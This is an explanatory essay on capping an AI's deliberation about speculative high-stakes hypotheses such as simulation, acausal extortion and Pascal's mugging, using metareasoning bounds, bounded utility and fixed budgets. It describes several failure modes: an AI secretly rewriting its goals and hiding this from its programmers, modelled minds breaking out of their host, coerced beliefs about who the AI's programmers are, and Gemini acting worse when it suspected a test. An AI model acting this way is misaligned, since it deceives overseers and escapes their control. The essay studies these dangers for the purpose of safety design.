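# Limits on inquiry for AI reasoners: fixed budgets, satisficing and domain restrictions

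## The question and the terms it needs

Limits on inquiry are rules that determine how much a reasoner thinks about a question before it acts or turns to something else. People follow such rules constantly but rarely state them. Designers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems must either state them or let the system calculate how much to think. Both approaches work tolerably well for most questions, but speculative high-stakes hypotheses cause trouble. These hypotheses have a very low probability and little evidence behind them, but if true, they would make an enormous difference to the things the reasoner values. A reasoner that picks its topics by multiplying probability by stakes can end up devoting most of its effort to them. A cap is any limit on how much deliberation the reasoner gives to a hypothesis, a class of hypotheses or a topic.

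### A chemistry task and a distant superintelligence

Suppose a company asks an AI system for a cheaper way to make an industrial solvent. The system plans many steps ahead and has a lot of computing power. While checking what could make its plan fail, it considers the possibility that its whole situation, including its laboratory readings, is a simulation run by a superintelligence (a mind far more capable than any human) in some remote part of the universe. The superintelligence might punish the system severely unless it abandons the solvent and does something else, such as rewriting its own goals. Nothing in the chemistry is evidence for or against this possibility.

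How much thought does this hypothesis deserve? The company would presumably say none, since it is paying for solvent chemistry. A system that weighs probabilities against stakes might give it a great deal. The designers could choose between these answers in advance, for all cases, or the system could choose case by case, using a calculation that the hypothesis itself may distort.

The case is invented, but philosophers have taken its parts seriously. Nick Bostrom published an argument in 2003 about whether we live in a computer simulation. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ* he gives the hypothesis that we do a "substantial probability", but he adds that the argument shows only that at least one of three possibilities is true, not which. He also described "anthropic capture", a way that believing the hypothesis might restrain an AI. As Habdank (2026) summarizes it in *A testable framework for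 AI alignment*, an AI with modest, easily satisfied goals that takes the simulation hypothesis seriously may behave in ways it expects its simulators to reward.

An AI with insatiable goals may reason the other way, according to *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020). In an invented example, an AI might think there is a 90% chance it is in a simulation, where obeying the simulators earns it 10 units of value and ignoring them earns nothing. If it is in the real world, obeying imaginary simulators still earns 10 units, but ignoring them earns 1,000. Obeying is worth 10 units on average and ignoring is worth 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, so the AI does better by ignoring the simulators even though it thinks they probably exist. An AI with less to gain in the real world could hold the same belief and obey.

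### Reasoning with limited means

The averaging in that example comes from expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under uncertainty. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the agent's own standards. To get an option's expected utility, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* uses a bet with even chances of losing 10 euros and winning 20. If utility equals the money won or lost, the bet is worth ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5 euros. If the chance of losing rises to two thirds, the bet is worth nothing. On this account, a perfectly rational agent takes the option with the highest expected utility.

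The sum leaves out the effort of working it out. In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage wrote that the theory, taken literally, requires a person who must bet on a remote digit of pi to compute the digit first, even when the computing costs more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could include this cost, and suspected, but could not show, that trying to include it would lead to paradox. One possible reason for the worry is that deciding how long to think also takes effort, which the theory would have to include too.

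Every actual reasoner is a bounded reasoner, with finite memory, time and computing power. These limits affect even routine tasks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* discusses the fact that no human being could check all of their beliefs for consistency. A hundred separate beliefs already allow 2^100 combinations of true and false, which is more than a million trillion trillion. In the 1950s Herbert Simon, who coined the term "bounded rationality", proposed abandoning the perfectly rational "economic man" and studying behavior that fits the information and computing capacity organisms really have.

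Simon's best-known idea along these lines is satisficing, which means accepting any option that meets a set standard instead of seeking the best one. A satisficing chemist who needs to cut costs by 20% takes the first route that does so, without checking whether another would cut them by 25%. Metareasoning is the more general activity of deciding which computations to perform and when to stop and act. The usual test is whether a computation is expected to improve the final decision enough to justify the time and other resources it uses. The solvent system is metareasoning when it decides whether the simulation idea merits another minute.

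### Threats that need no message

The imagined superintelligence never contacts the solvent system. Any influence it has comes from the system imagining it, which makes the case an instance of acausal extortion, a variant of acausal trade. The LessWrong entry *Acausal trade* describes two agents who each benefit by predicting what the other wants and doing it, with no communication and no direct evidence that the other exists. For example, one civilization might make some paperclips because a civilization it will never meet likes them, expecting the other to treat its animals kindly in return. Extortion uses a penalty instead of a favor. *Is acausal extortion possible* defines it as one agent applying a negative incentive to influence another, where the incentive works when the victim models the threatener. An agent that never models the threatener therefore can't be extorted in this way.

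It is doubtful that such threats could succeed. Raemon's *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a LessWrong post for readers distressed by the idea, reproduces AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2014 explanation of why they fail against humans. Once the victim has made its choice, carrying out the punishment uses resources and gains nothing. A threatener would much rather have the victim believe in the punishment than carry it out, so a victim has reason to be afraid only if it knows the threatener's reasoning in great detail. Yudkowsky thought that nobody on Earth had that knowledge. People replying to *Is acausal extortion possible* add that for any being that demands one action, one can imagine another that demands the opposite. The person who asked the question answered that a reasoner could still weight the demands by how probable each being is.

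Yudkowsky's reply depends on human limitations that an advanced AI may not share. In a comment on Raemon's post, Wei Dai, a longtime writer on decision theory, agreed that extortion between humans and AIs probably does not work, but worried about the period after people develop advanced AI, when that argument would no longer apply.

### Four dangers of modeling distant minds

Yudkowsky's *Modeling distant superintelligences*, a page on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, lists four dangers, including extortion. In his example, an AI models a superintelligence devoted to making paperclips and concludes that something very bad will happen unless the AI immediately changes its own goals to making paperclips and hides the change from its programmers.

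A second danger is break-out. To predict a hostile superintelligence well, an AI may have to run something close to a working copy of it, and the copy might then take control of the system running it. The defense of this worry, in the discussion below the page, focuses on an AI whose preferences limit it to a fraction of what it could do. Such an AI could contain a smaller, hostile mind that doesn't limit itself in this way.

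Arbital's companion page, *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI*, explains how an AI's beliefs about its surroundings can also be coerced. A superintelligence runs many copies of an AI, so alike that the original cannot tell by introspection whether it is one of them. If there are a million copies and the AI thinks itself equally likely to be any of them or the original, it puts the chance of being the original at one in 1,000,001. If its goal is to do what its programmers want, and it understands "programmers" as whoever causes the keystrokes it receives, it will conclude that the superintelligence causes them. It will then serve the superintelligence, even though no one has changed its code. The immediate harm comes from the AI's own model of the superintelligence, so an AI that never builds the model is safe from the attack.

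Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubted in the comments that a competent AI would get into this state. An AI that is 99.999% sure it is in a simulation will make predictions on that basis, and they will keep failing. He thought the AI should have learned better by the hundredth failure, and that if it hadn't, the problem was a failure of learning. The reply was that the belief might be correct. Simulating an early AI would take a superintelligence very little computation, so it might really run the million copies, and a safeguard that removes only false beliefs would then leave this one in place. The disagreement depends largely on whether it is sensible for an AI to treat itself as a random draw from all its copies, which Christiano thought was a mistake.

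The remaining danger, which Yudkowsky calls mindcrime, is harm to beings the AI itself creates. An AI that models an alien civilization in enough detail might create sentient beings inside its computation, then make them suffer or delete them when the calculation ends. This could happen without a hostile superintelligence or a threat. All four dangers require a highly capable AI, and according to the page, an agent is safe to the extent that it cannot model a dangerous mind or reason about the relevant decision theories. Yudkowsky's remedy is that the first advanced AI should not think about aliens at all. Objections to this remedy include the argument in *For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation*.

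### Capping thought and capping action

Designers can limit inquiry in milder ways than a ban. An inquiry budget fixes an amount of computation, time or tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes), regardless of the stakes. For example, the solvent system might get 500 tokens to consider whether its laboratory is real. A satisficing rule ends the inquiry once an answer is good enough, for instance when the system is 95% confident that its route will work. A domain-scoped objective changes the system's goal so that only outcomes in a given domain count. If the goal depends only on the cost and purity of the solvent, events in remote parts of the universe cannot affect the system's score, so it has less reason to think about them.

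All of these limit thinking. A limit on action is separate, and an agent may have either without the other. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) describes an agent, Fiona, who receives a blackmail demand from someone able to predict her response. When she imagines refusing, she imagines being the sort of agent who refuses, and a blackmailer who foresaw that would never have sent the demand. She refuses, but only after thinking the threat through in full, since her policy does nothing to shorten her thinking. A solvent system built like her could resist extortion and still spend a week of computing on imaginary threateners. It would also remain exposed to break-out and mindcrime, since both happen during the modeling, before it decides how to act.

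The reverse arrangement may be worse. If the system has one second to consider the simulation idea and no rule about what to do with the result, it might guess that the probability is one in a billion and the punishment a trillion times worse than losing the solvent contract. The expected loss would then equal a thousand contracts, so the system would abandon the chemistry and try to appease a being it has barely considered. With more time, it might have found the opposing threateners or the reasons to expect a bluff. A cap on thought therefore also needs a rule for what the agent should do about a hypothesis when the time runs out.

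Present-day language models show both patterns in a mundane form. *Gemini's hypothetical present*, one user's informal account from February 2026, describes how Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro often took current news for fiction because the news postdated its training. When the user asked who led the US Department of War, the model considered in its reasoning whether the search results came from an alternate reality or a satire, but it still answered correctly. The user found that the model typically spent many tokens on elaborate hypotheticals and nearly always gave a reasonable answer. *Models may behave worse when eval aware* reports tests in which the suspicion did affect the model's behavior. Gemini sometimes took more undesired actions when it reasoned that its environment was contrived, typically because it treated the situation as a puzzle to solve or a simulation without consequences.

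### Whether a cap lasts

A capable AI might be able to rewrite its own code or build a successor, in which case a cap would hold only if the AI chose to keep it. A way of deciding is reflectively consistent if an agent using it would approve of continuing to use it, though the agent might approve of other ways too. It is reflectively stable if the agent would choose to keep it, and to build it into successors, over the alternatives.

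Suppose a retiring cook must name a successor. She is a committed vegetarian and is content with any dinner that is good enough. Her vegetarianism is reflectively stable, because she will hand the kitchen only to someone who shares it. Her easygoing standard is merely consistent. She would appoint another easygoing cook, but she would be equally willing to appoint a perfectionist, whose dinners are good enough too. The entry *Reflective stability* on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research, makes the same point about satisficing AIs, which may approve of building a maximizer.

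Little has been written directly about caps on this kind of deliberation, and most of it is in forum posts, wiki entries and their comments. Raemon remarks that few places on the internet have people who know acausal trade well enough to explain it. The underlying decision theory is far more settled. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern axiomatized expected utility in 1944, and economists, philosophers and computer scientists have worked on the costs of thinking since Simon and Savage. Claims about what a distant superintelligence would do have had no comparable scrutiny, so they deserve less confidence than the decision theory they rely on.

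## Why high stakes draw a reasoner's deliberation

For the solvent system, deciding whether the simulation idea merits another minute is separate from choosing a synthesis route. AI researchers have formalized this kind of decision mathematically. The mathematics shows why the value of further deliberation can grow with the stakes, and some conditions under which it doesn't.

### Deciding what to compute

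In 1968 I. J. Good proposed that a chess program could pick its next calculation by how much that calculation was expected to improve the move. In *Selecting Computations*, Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014) develop the idea into what they call a metalevel decision problem, where the choices are about thinking instead of acting in the world. The agent has several possible actions, each with an unknown utility. Its state is what it believes about those utilities, given the results of every computation so far. In each state it can run another computation, which moves it to a new state depending on the result, or stop and take the action that looks best on its current beliefs. Its reward for stopping is the expected utility of that action. An optimal agent maximizes this reward minus a constant c for each computation it ran.

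In this model, thinking is useful only if it might change the choice. If the solvent system favors one route over another and no simulation result could reverse the ranking, the simulation has no value. If the routes are nearly level, a simulation that takes little compute may be well worth running. In *Learning to select computations*, Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) define the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision if the agent runs it and then continues optimally, minus a penalty for the whole sequence of computations. The agent stops when no computation has a positive value.

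In the model, the only downside of a computation is the time and resources it uses, but thinking about some questions can do other harm. Finding the optimal policy also usually takes far too much work, so practical systems approximate it.

### A ceiling on thought

The most that any amount of thinking can be worth is the value of perfect information, which is how much better the agent would expect to do if it learned the truth before choosing. Write U_i for the true utility of action i and μ_i for its expected utility on current beliefs. The value of perfect information is then E[max U_i] − max μ_i, where E stands for the expected value. Theorem 5 of *Selecting Computations* turns this into a limit on N, the number of computations an optimal agent performs:

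E[N] ≤ (E[max U_i] − max μ_i) / c

An agent that stops at once gets an expected utility of max μ_i, so an optimal agent must do at least that well after subtracting the utility it loses by computing. No amount of computation can raise the expected utility of its final choice above E[max U_i]. On average, then, it can lose at most E[max U_i] − max μ_i by computing. Since each computation reduces utility by c, the average number of computations is at most that difference divided by c.

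This is an upper bound, and it applies only to the average. Hay and colleagues describe an agent choosing between an action that succeeds half the time and another whose chance of success is either one third or two thirds. Each simulated success of the second action doubles the odds in favor of two thirds, and each simulated failure halves them, so a success followed by a failure returns the odds to their starting value. If each computation reduces the agent's payoff by a small enough amount, the agent should then keep simulating. This could happen any number of times, although long runs are exponentially improbable and the agent eventually stops with probability one. If the second action's chance of success is instead equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, they prove that the number of computations has a fixed limit. When each computation subtracts 0.001 from the payoff and success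 is worth 1, the optimal agent never runs more than 247.

Hay and colleagues measure utility on a scale from 0 to 1, but the bound depends only on the ratio of utility to cost. Multiplying everything at stake by S is therefore the same as dividing c by S, so a reasoner facing enormous stakes is in the same position as one whose cost of thinking is close to zero.

### One chance in a billion

Suppose a speculative high-stakes hypothesis has a probability of 10^-9 and two equally likely variants that call for opposite responses. In one variant, for example, a superintelligence might reward the solvent system for abandoning its task and punish it for redoubling its efforts, while in the other it might do the reverse. If the hypothesis is true, the right response gains S and the wrong one loses S. If it is false, neither response matters. Doing nothing gives 0 in either case, and each computation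 subtracts 1 from the payoff.

Without further thought, either response is an even bet between gaining and losing S, so both are worth 0, the same as doing nothing. An agent that knew the truth would gain S in the one case in a billion where the hypothesis holds, so the value of perfect information is 10^-9 × S. This limits worthwhile deliberation to a million computations when S = 10^15 and a billion when S = 10^18, although the evidence for the hypothesis is equally poor in both cases.

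How close an optimal agent comes to the ceiling depends on what it learns from each computation. If each computation gives two-to-one evidence about which variant would hold, as in the example with the successes and failures, the agent does best to continue until one variant is far enough ahead. Its confidence grows so fast that it never needs close to a billion steps.

| Stakes S | Ceiling on expected computations | Expected computations with two-to-one evidence |
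|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | 1,000 | about 27 |
| 10^15 | 1,000,000 | about 57 |
| 10^18 | 1,000,000,000 | about 87 |

Each thousandfold rise in the stakes adds about thirty computations. If all speculative hypotheses were like this, nobody would need to cap them.

But suppose the thinking is more like a search, in which each computation has one chance in 500 million of revealing the right response and otherwise reveals nothing. At S = 10^15 a computation gains the agent 0.002 on average and loses it 1, so the agent never starts. At S = 10^18 the average gain is 2, so the agent starts, has no reason to stop until it succeeds, and expects to run 500 million computations. Questions about distant superintelligences probably resemble this search more than they resemble the table, because the solvent system cannot observe its subject and has few ways to check a conclusion. This is a judgment about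 the subject matter and doesn't follow from the theorem.

Callaway and colleagues also warn that the ceiling can be very loose when a problem has many unknowns, since an optimal agent might reason about only a few of them. But they found that the ceiling matters more as the penalty for each computation falls. In one test, an agent gained 1 for correctly predicting which of two outcomes would occur and lost 1 for a wrong prediction. It could gather evidence first, at a small penalty per piece. The researchers calculated the exact value of each further computation and fitted it with a weighted sum of the value of perfect information, the immediate benefit of one computation, and its penalty. The value of perfect information had a weight of zero when the penalty was 0.1 and 0.76 when it was 0.001. Since lowering the penalty is equivalent to raising the stakes here, an agent with more at stake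 judges its next computation less by the immediate benefit and more by the value of perfect information.

An agent that looks only one computation ahead would avoid much of this. With two-to-one evidence, it runs one computation to break the tie. A second could only confirm its choice or restore the tie, which on average adds nothing, so the agent stops after one, whatever S is. Hay and colleagues point out that such shortsighted agents tend to stop too early, because changing one's mind often takes more than one computation. This agent would act on a two-to-one guess even with 10^18 at stake. It saves computing time because it is bad at metareasoning, so a designer who improved its metareasoning would remove the protection.

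### When the response is already known

In a variant of the example, only one response is useful. The agent knows which one, and responding costs 100 whether or not the hypothesis is true. At S = 10^15, responding brings in a million on average, so the agent responds at once. Learning the truth first would help only by saving the 100 in the overwhelmingly likely case that the hypothesis is false. Thinking is therefore worth at most about 100, which justifies at most about 100 computations, even at S = 10^18 or S = 10^30. Below S = 10^11, the average benefit of responding is less than its cost, so the agent ignores the hypothesis by default, and thinking is worth even less.

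So high stakes draw thought only where the right response is unclear. Otherwise they simply lead the agent to act, as in Pascal's mugging, a puzzle that Yudkowsky posed in 2007 and Bostrom took up in a 2009 paper. In Bostrom's version, as *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* retells it, a mugger asks an agent how likely he is to keep any promise he makes. The agent says one in a quadrillion, and the mugger asks for 20 now in exchange for 100 quadrillion tomorrow. The promise is worth 100 on average, so the agent pays, expecting a profit of 80, and the mugger can repeat the offer until the agent has nothing left. If the agent had named a smaller probability, the mugger could have promised a larger sum. Very large numbers can be described in a few words, so the promised sum can grow much faster than the probability shrinks.

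The agent pays the mugger after little deliberation, but it would have more to think about if a second mugger promised the same sum for refusing the first. People often answer Pascal's original wager, that one should believe in God for the sake of an infinite reward, by pointing out that some other god might reward disbelief, so the possibilities cancel. The replies about opposing demands in acausal extortion work the same way. This may be right as a guide to action, but it makes the problem of deliberation worse, because the two opposed muggers are variants of one hypothesis. If one is even slightly more credible than the other, finding out which could be extremely valuable, so an agent that allots thought by expected value will investigate.

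### Fanaticism

Philosophers call the underlying disposition fanaticism. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines it as judging that, for any guaranteed amount of value and any probability above zero, some finite prize is large enough to make that chance of winning it better than the guarantee. The paper's example is a choice between two ways of giving away $2,000. One is to buy malaria nets, which would certainly save one life. The other is to fund speculative research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter, which has a minute chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the far future. An agent that maximizes expected value and counts every life equally funds the research even if its chance of success is one in 10^100.

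Less extreme numbers can have the same effect. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, imagine a firefighting robot that must choose between a room with one collapsed person and a room that may hold four. The robot gives 99% credence to a utilitarian theory, under which the four-person room scores −1 and the one-person room −2. It gives the other 1% to a theory of absolute duties, under which they score −10,000 and −1,000. Weighting the scores by credence gives about −101 for the four-person room and −12 for the one-person room, so the robot goes to the one collapsed person because of a theory to which it gives only 1% credence.

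Fanaticism is hard to dismiss because the alternatives are unattractive too. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) describe a dying man who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers him ten years at a probability of 0.999, then a hundred years at 0.999 squared, and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and cuts the chance by a tenth of a percent, which seems too good to refuse. After 50,000 trades, his chance of living is below one in 10^21, and he dies that night. Anyone who wants to avoid this outcome must either refuse one of the trades, and so let a tiny increase in risk outweigh any gain in years, or deny that a chain of improvements adds up to an improvement. Beckstead and Thomas call refusing a trade on these grounds timid and accepting every trade reckless. Their recklessness is nearly the same as Wilkinson's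 fanaticism.

Many people instinctively side with the timid. Wilkinson replies that instincts about small probabilities are unreliable. He cites experiments in which people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss, and in which jurors were as ready to convict on fingerprint evidence when its false-positive rate was one in a hundred as when it was one in a million. Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that the intuitions against fanaticism are untenable in full generality.

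Recklessness also has serious problems. Beckstead and Thomas show that, on weak assumptions, a reckless agent must prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any guaranteed finite payoff. For such an agent, if a hypothesis has infinite stakes and the right response is unclear, perfect information has infinite value, and Theorem 5 sets no limit on how long the agent thinks. Finite prizes with no upper limit can have the same effect. In the St Petersburg gamble, which pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, each term adds 1 to the expected value, so the sum grows without limit. Such an agent could have no optimal point at which to stop thinking, which is a stronger practical argument against unbounded stakes than the strangeness of the choices they lead to.

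### Putting a bound on utility

The most direct remedy is to give the agent a bounded utility function. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 and each computation reduces utility by 10^-6. The right response to the one-in-a-billion hypothesis can then gain at most 1, so perfect information is worth at most 10^-9. Dividing that by 10^-6 gives a ceiling of a thousandth of a computation, so the optimal agent runs none. If perfect information about a choice of synthesis route is worth 0.1, the agent could still run up to 100,000 computations on that choice.

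Rescaling the utilities isn't enough to achieve this. If some outcome matters 10^15 times as much as the cost of a computation, a designer can squeeze all the utilities into the range from 0 to 1, but the cost per computation then shrinks to 10^-15 and the ceiling is still a million. The protection comes from the substantive assumption that no possible outcome is worth more than a million computations. Together, the bound and the cost set a probability floor, here one in a million, below which the agent doesn't consider a possibility, whatever its stakes. The floor falls with the cost per computation, c, so a bound that protects today's system may not protect a successor on faster hardware. At c = 10^-12, for example, the same hypothesis could justify up to a thousand computations.

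Choosing the bound is also awkward. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* imagines an immortal agent that can value at most 20 billion units of pleasure and, once it reaches the limit, sees no reason to do anything more, even eat. If the designers set the limit too high, the agent is vulnerable to mugging again, and if they set it too low, it gives up early. Threats add another difficulty because they require a bound on how bad things can get, which is the bound that matters for the solvent system. Beckstead and Thomas find this harder to accept than a bound on how good things can get, since an extra year of suffering doesn't seem to matter less just because many others came before it.

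Wilkinson's main objection is that a bounded agent's choices depend on events that have nothing to do with them. He calls it the Egyptology Objection, after an older argument in population ethics. Suppose the agent cares about the total value in all of history, v, and has the bounded utility function v / (v + 100). It can add 10 units of value for certain or take an even chance of adding 21. If everything that happened before today was worth 0, the agent chooses the certain 10, which has an expected utility of about 0.091, compared with 0.087 for the gamble. If the past was worth more than 110, the gamble has the higher expected utility, though only slightly when the past was worth 1,000. What happened in ancient Egypt may therefore determine which option is better, even though the agent's choice cannot affect it.

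The bounded agent therefore has a reason to study history before it acts. If it thinks the past was equally likely to be worth 0 or 1,000, learning which it was has a value of about 0.000016, which justifies up to 16 computations at c = 10^-6. Bounding utility thus ends one inquiry into remote matters but opens another. The new inquiry is far shorter than a billion computations, and it can't grow without limit as the old one could, because the total value of anything lies between 0 and 1. Bounded utility still works as a way to limit deliberation, but it looks worse as an account of what is worth doing, since an agent that means to help people shouldn't need to study ancient Egypt first.

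Agents that reject fanaticism but keep their choices independent of known past events face what Wilkinson calls the Indology Objection, after the study of ancient India. If such an agent is uncertain in the right way about the value of life in the Indus Valley 4,000 years ago, it must judge a long shot better than a sure thing. Yet it knows that if it researched the question, it would judge the long shot no better, whatever it found. The argument relies on distributions that give substantial probability to extreme values. The premises of the Egyptology arguments are also disputed, and Wilkinson (2023) defends them in *Egyptology and Fanaticism* against objections from the philosophers Russell and Goodsell.

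A bound can itself lead an agent to favor improbable hypotheses. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians record a happy past but can't quite rule out a conspiracy that hid a terrible one. If the record is right, the world is already near the upper bound, so a modest benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. Even a small benefit to a few people counts for more if the conspiracy happened, because there is then plenty of room for improvement. A bounded agent may therefore prefer a policy that helps only a few people, and only if the conspiracy happened. A solvent system near its maximum score could be in a similar position, with its remaining opportunities mostly in worlds where its records are false. The bound still limits how much thought those worlds can justify, but it doesn't direct that thought toward likelier ones.

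### Whether extreme estimates are mistakes

One can also reply by questioning the numbers that go into the utility function, without changing the function itself. An agent that compares many options using imperfect estimates and picks the one with the highest estimate tends to pick one it has overestimated. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Suppose ten options are each truly worth 100, and the agent's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 20. The highest estimate will average about 131, so the agent expects about 131 and gets 100. This bias comes from choosing the highest estimate, even though each estimate is unbiased on its own.

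An agent that ranks possible topics of thought by their estimated value can invent speculative hypotheses without limit. Its estimates of their stakes are little better than guesses, so the topics it ranks highest will largely be those with the wildest guesses. The standard correction is to pull each estimate toward what is normal for options of that kind, and to pull harder when the estimate is less reliable. Suppose values in some class cluster around 0 with a standard deviation of 100, values and errors are both normally distributed, and an estimate's typical error is as large as the estimate itself. An estimate of 100 then shrinks to 50, one of 1,000 to about 10, and one of a million to 0.01, so past a certain point a more extravagant claim deserves less attention than a modest one.

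*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* also describes a related answer from Robin Hanson. Very few people can ever decide the fate of 20 quadrillion others, so the chance of being one of them should fall roughly in proportion to the number affected. In the worked example, if the stakes rise from 10^15 to 10^18 and the probability falls from 10^-9 to 10^-12, the ceiling stays at a million computations. The rule stops the ceiling from growing but doesn't lower it for an agent that already found the smaller claim worth a million computations. It also gives strange results elsewhere. A remedy for global warming might affect billions or trillions of future people, so the rule would put the initial odds of humanity being able to do anything about the problem at one in hundreds of billions or worse.

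Any reasoner that selects topics by estimated value is subject to the curse and should correct for it. Whether the correction is strong enough depends on the shape of the agent's prior, meaning its beliefs before it sees the estimate. The figures above assume a normal distribution, which makes very large values almost impossible. An agent that thinks enormous stakes are rare, but less rare than a normal distribution implies, will shrink the same estimates much less, and the speculative hypothesis can still rank first. It is hard to see what evidence a designer could use to determine which prior is right, because the disagreement is entirely about cases nobody has observed.

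Distrust can also raise a probability estimate. Beckstead and Thomas note that when stakes become extreme, it is natural to wonder whether one's evidence is sound or whether someone is playing a trick. Those doubts apply to the tiny probability as much as to the enormous prize. Suppose the agent puts the hypothesis at one in a billion but allows one chance in a thousand that its reasoning went wrong and the real figure is one in ten thousand. Its overall probability then becomes about one in ten million, a hundred times higher than before. A probability close to zero can be too low by far more than it can be too high. An agent that allots thought by its expected value also has reason to work out how much to correct its estimates, and with 10^18 at stake, it could justify a very long investigation into whether they were mistaken.

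## Fixed budgets for a line of inquiry

A fixed inquiry budget limits how long a system can think, regardless of the stakes. A meter counts the resources the system uses, and a mechanism outside its deliberation ends the inquiry when the count reaches the limit. For example, a budget of 1,000 computations stays the same whether a one-in-a-billion hypothesis has 10^15 or 10^18 at stake. Most of the difficulties come from specifying what those computations are for.

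### A limit on each question

The simplest fixed budget gives every question the same limit. Yudkowsky included such a rule in a list of design principles he wrote in 2022 as part of a cowritten online novel. In the story, the people of a more cautious world have planned how to build a limited AI if an emergency forces them to. The principles describe corrigibility, roughly the properties that keep an AI from turning on its makers when they have built it imperfectly. No proofs or experiments support the list, though Yudkowsky had already written about some of its items more seriously elsewhere.

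Under the principle of "taskishness", an AI's task must be bounded in space, in time, and in the knowledge and effort it requires. For example, an animated broom told to fill a cauldron floods the workshop because its owner didn't specify how long the cauldron should stay full, or that a 99.9% chance of its being full is as good as 99.99%. The same bounds apply to every subtask in the AI's thinking, which has "no 'while' loops, only 'for' loops". In programming, a while loop repeats until some condition holds, which may never happen, and a for loop repeats a preset number of times. The AI therefore lists ten members of a category instead of all of them, and looks for a strategy until it finds one or five minutes have passed.

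After five minutes without a strategy, the AI needs something to fall back on. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018), in *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, give an example in which an agent must judge whether a number below 2^40 is prime, with "pass" as the default answer. A correct answer is worth 10 and passing is worth 1, but the agent loses 10 if its program runs for more than 2^20 steps, about a million. The penalty cancels the reward for a correct answer that comes too late, so an agent that doubts it can finish in time does better to pass. For the solvent system, passing would mean carrying on with the chemistry as if the simulation idea had never come up.

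A uniform limit does not depend on what the agent already knows. In another of their examples, a safe with a 40-digit binary combination holds a secret worth $1,000,000. If the agent may try 2^20 combinations, it has about one chance in a million of opening the safe, so the budget is worth about a dollar. If the agent first learns 20 of the digits, it is certain to open the safe with the same budget.

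Stopping early also favors whatever the agent considers first. Halpern and colleagues show that when each piece of evidence takes effort to absorb, a rational agent eventually ignores any further evidence. Two agents with slightly different starting beliefs can then receive the same evidence in the same order and reach opposite conclusions. A system with a fixed budget that considers the argument for a threat first might use up its budget before it reaches the rebuttals.

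The worst problem with a fixed budget per question is deciding what counts as one question. The imagined superintelligence might want paperclips, or staples, or a particular arrangement of either, and each variant is arguably a new question. At 1,000 computations each, a million variants use a billion computations, the most that the value of perfect information could justify at S = 10^18. Listing only ten members of the category helps, but nested loops still multiply the number of questions. If each question leads to ten more, there are a million questions at the sixth level, even though every loop ends.

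### A limit on a class of hypotheses

Designers can avoid this by setting one budget for the whole class. The solvent system might get 1,000 computations for everything to do with simulations and distant minds, however many variants it can think of. The meter also needs computation to check whether a hypothesis belongs to the class. If each check takes ten computations, checking a million variants takes ten million before any inquiry starts, so the budget has to cover the checks as well.

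The system can include too many or too few hypotheses in a class. The laboratory readings are false if the laboratory is a simulation, but they are also false if a sensor has drifted, so a class that includes every hypothesis about false readings would stop the system from checking its instruments. A class that includes only hypotheses about simulations would miss the same idea described as a dream or a staged test. A class limit also does not determine which variants get the 1,000 computations. Most of a million variants will get none, and those that the system generates first may get them all.

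### Charging for computation

A charge for computation applies whatever the computation is about, so it doesn't require classifying computations by subject. Halpern and colleagues trace the idea of charging agents for computation to the economist Ariel Rubinstein. They contrast it with a tradition, begun by the game theorist Abraham Neyman, in which computation carries no charge but the agent can do only a limited amount, typically because it has a limited number of internal states.

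Under a charge, a good reasoner stops by itself. Hay and colleagues worked out where it stops in a simple choice between an action with a known chance of success, λ, and another whose chance is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After n simulations of the uncertain action, one more can improve the expected outcome by at most λ(1 − λ)/(n + 3), because each result shifts the average less than the one before. Once this figure is no greater than c, the charge per computation, another simulation isn't worth running. The same holds for every later simulation, so looking further ahead gives no reason to continue either. Theorem 10 therefore limits the number of computations to

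λ(1 − λ)/c − 3 ≤ 1/(4c) − 3

At c = 0.001, the right-hand side gives the limit of 247 from the previous section. If λ is 0.9, the limit is 87.

This budget follows from the optimal policy and changes with the stakes. If success is worth 1,000 instead of 1, c is effectively a thousandth of what it was, and the limit rises from 247 to 249,997, whereas an externally imposed budget would stay at 247. Designers can also combine the two by adding a deadline to the model, with elapsed time as part of the agent's state. An optimal agent then plans its computations around the deadline.

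The deadline in the prime-number example works as a fixed penalty. If a correct answer were worth 10^15, the agent would accept the loss of 10 and keep computing. Designers who want a limit that holds regardless of the stakes have to cut the computation off, because an agent with enough at stake will accept any fixed penalty.

A penalty that rises with use works more like a fixed limit. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, suggested one when Yudkowsky invited others to write their own lists of principles. In his proposal, every bit-flip in the system (a change of a single 0 or 1) reduces utility by an amount that could start very small and then climb steeply. The table applies two rising penalties to the one-in-a-billion hypothesis. Its figures are upper limits on the expected number of computations, calculated from the value of perfect information.

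| Stakes S | Every computation costs 1 | The nth computation costs n | Each costs twice the one before, starting at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | 1,000 | about 44 | about 10 |
| 10^15 | 1,000,000 | about 1,400 | about 20 |
| 10^18 | 1,000,000,000 | about 45,000 | about 30 |

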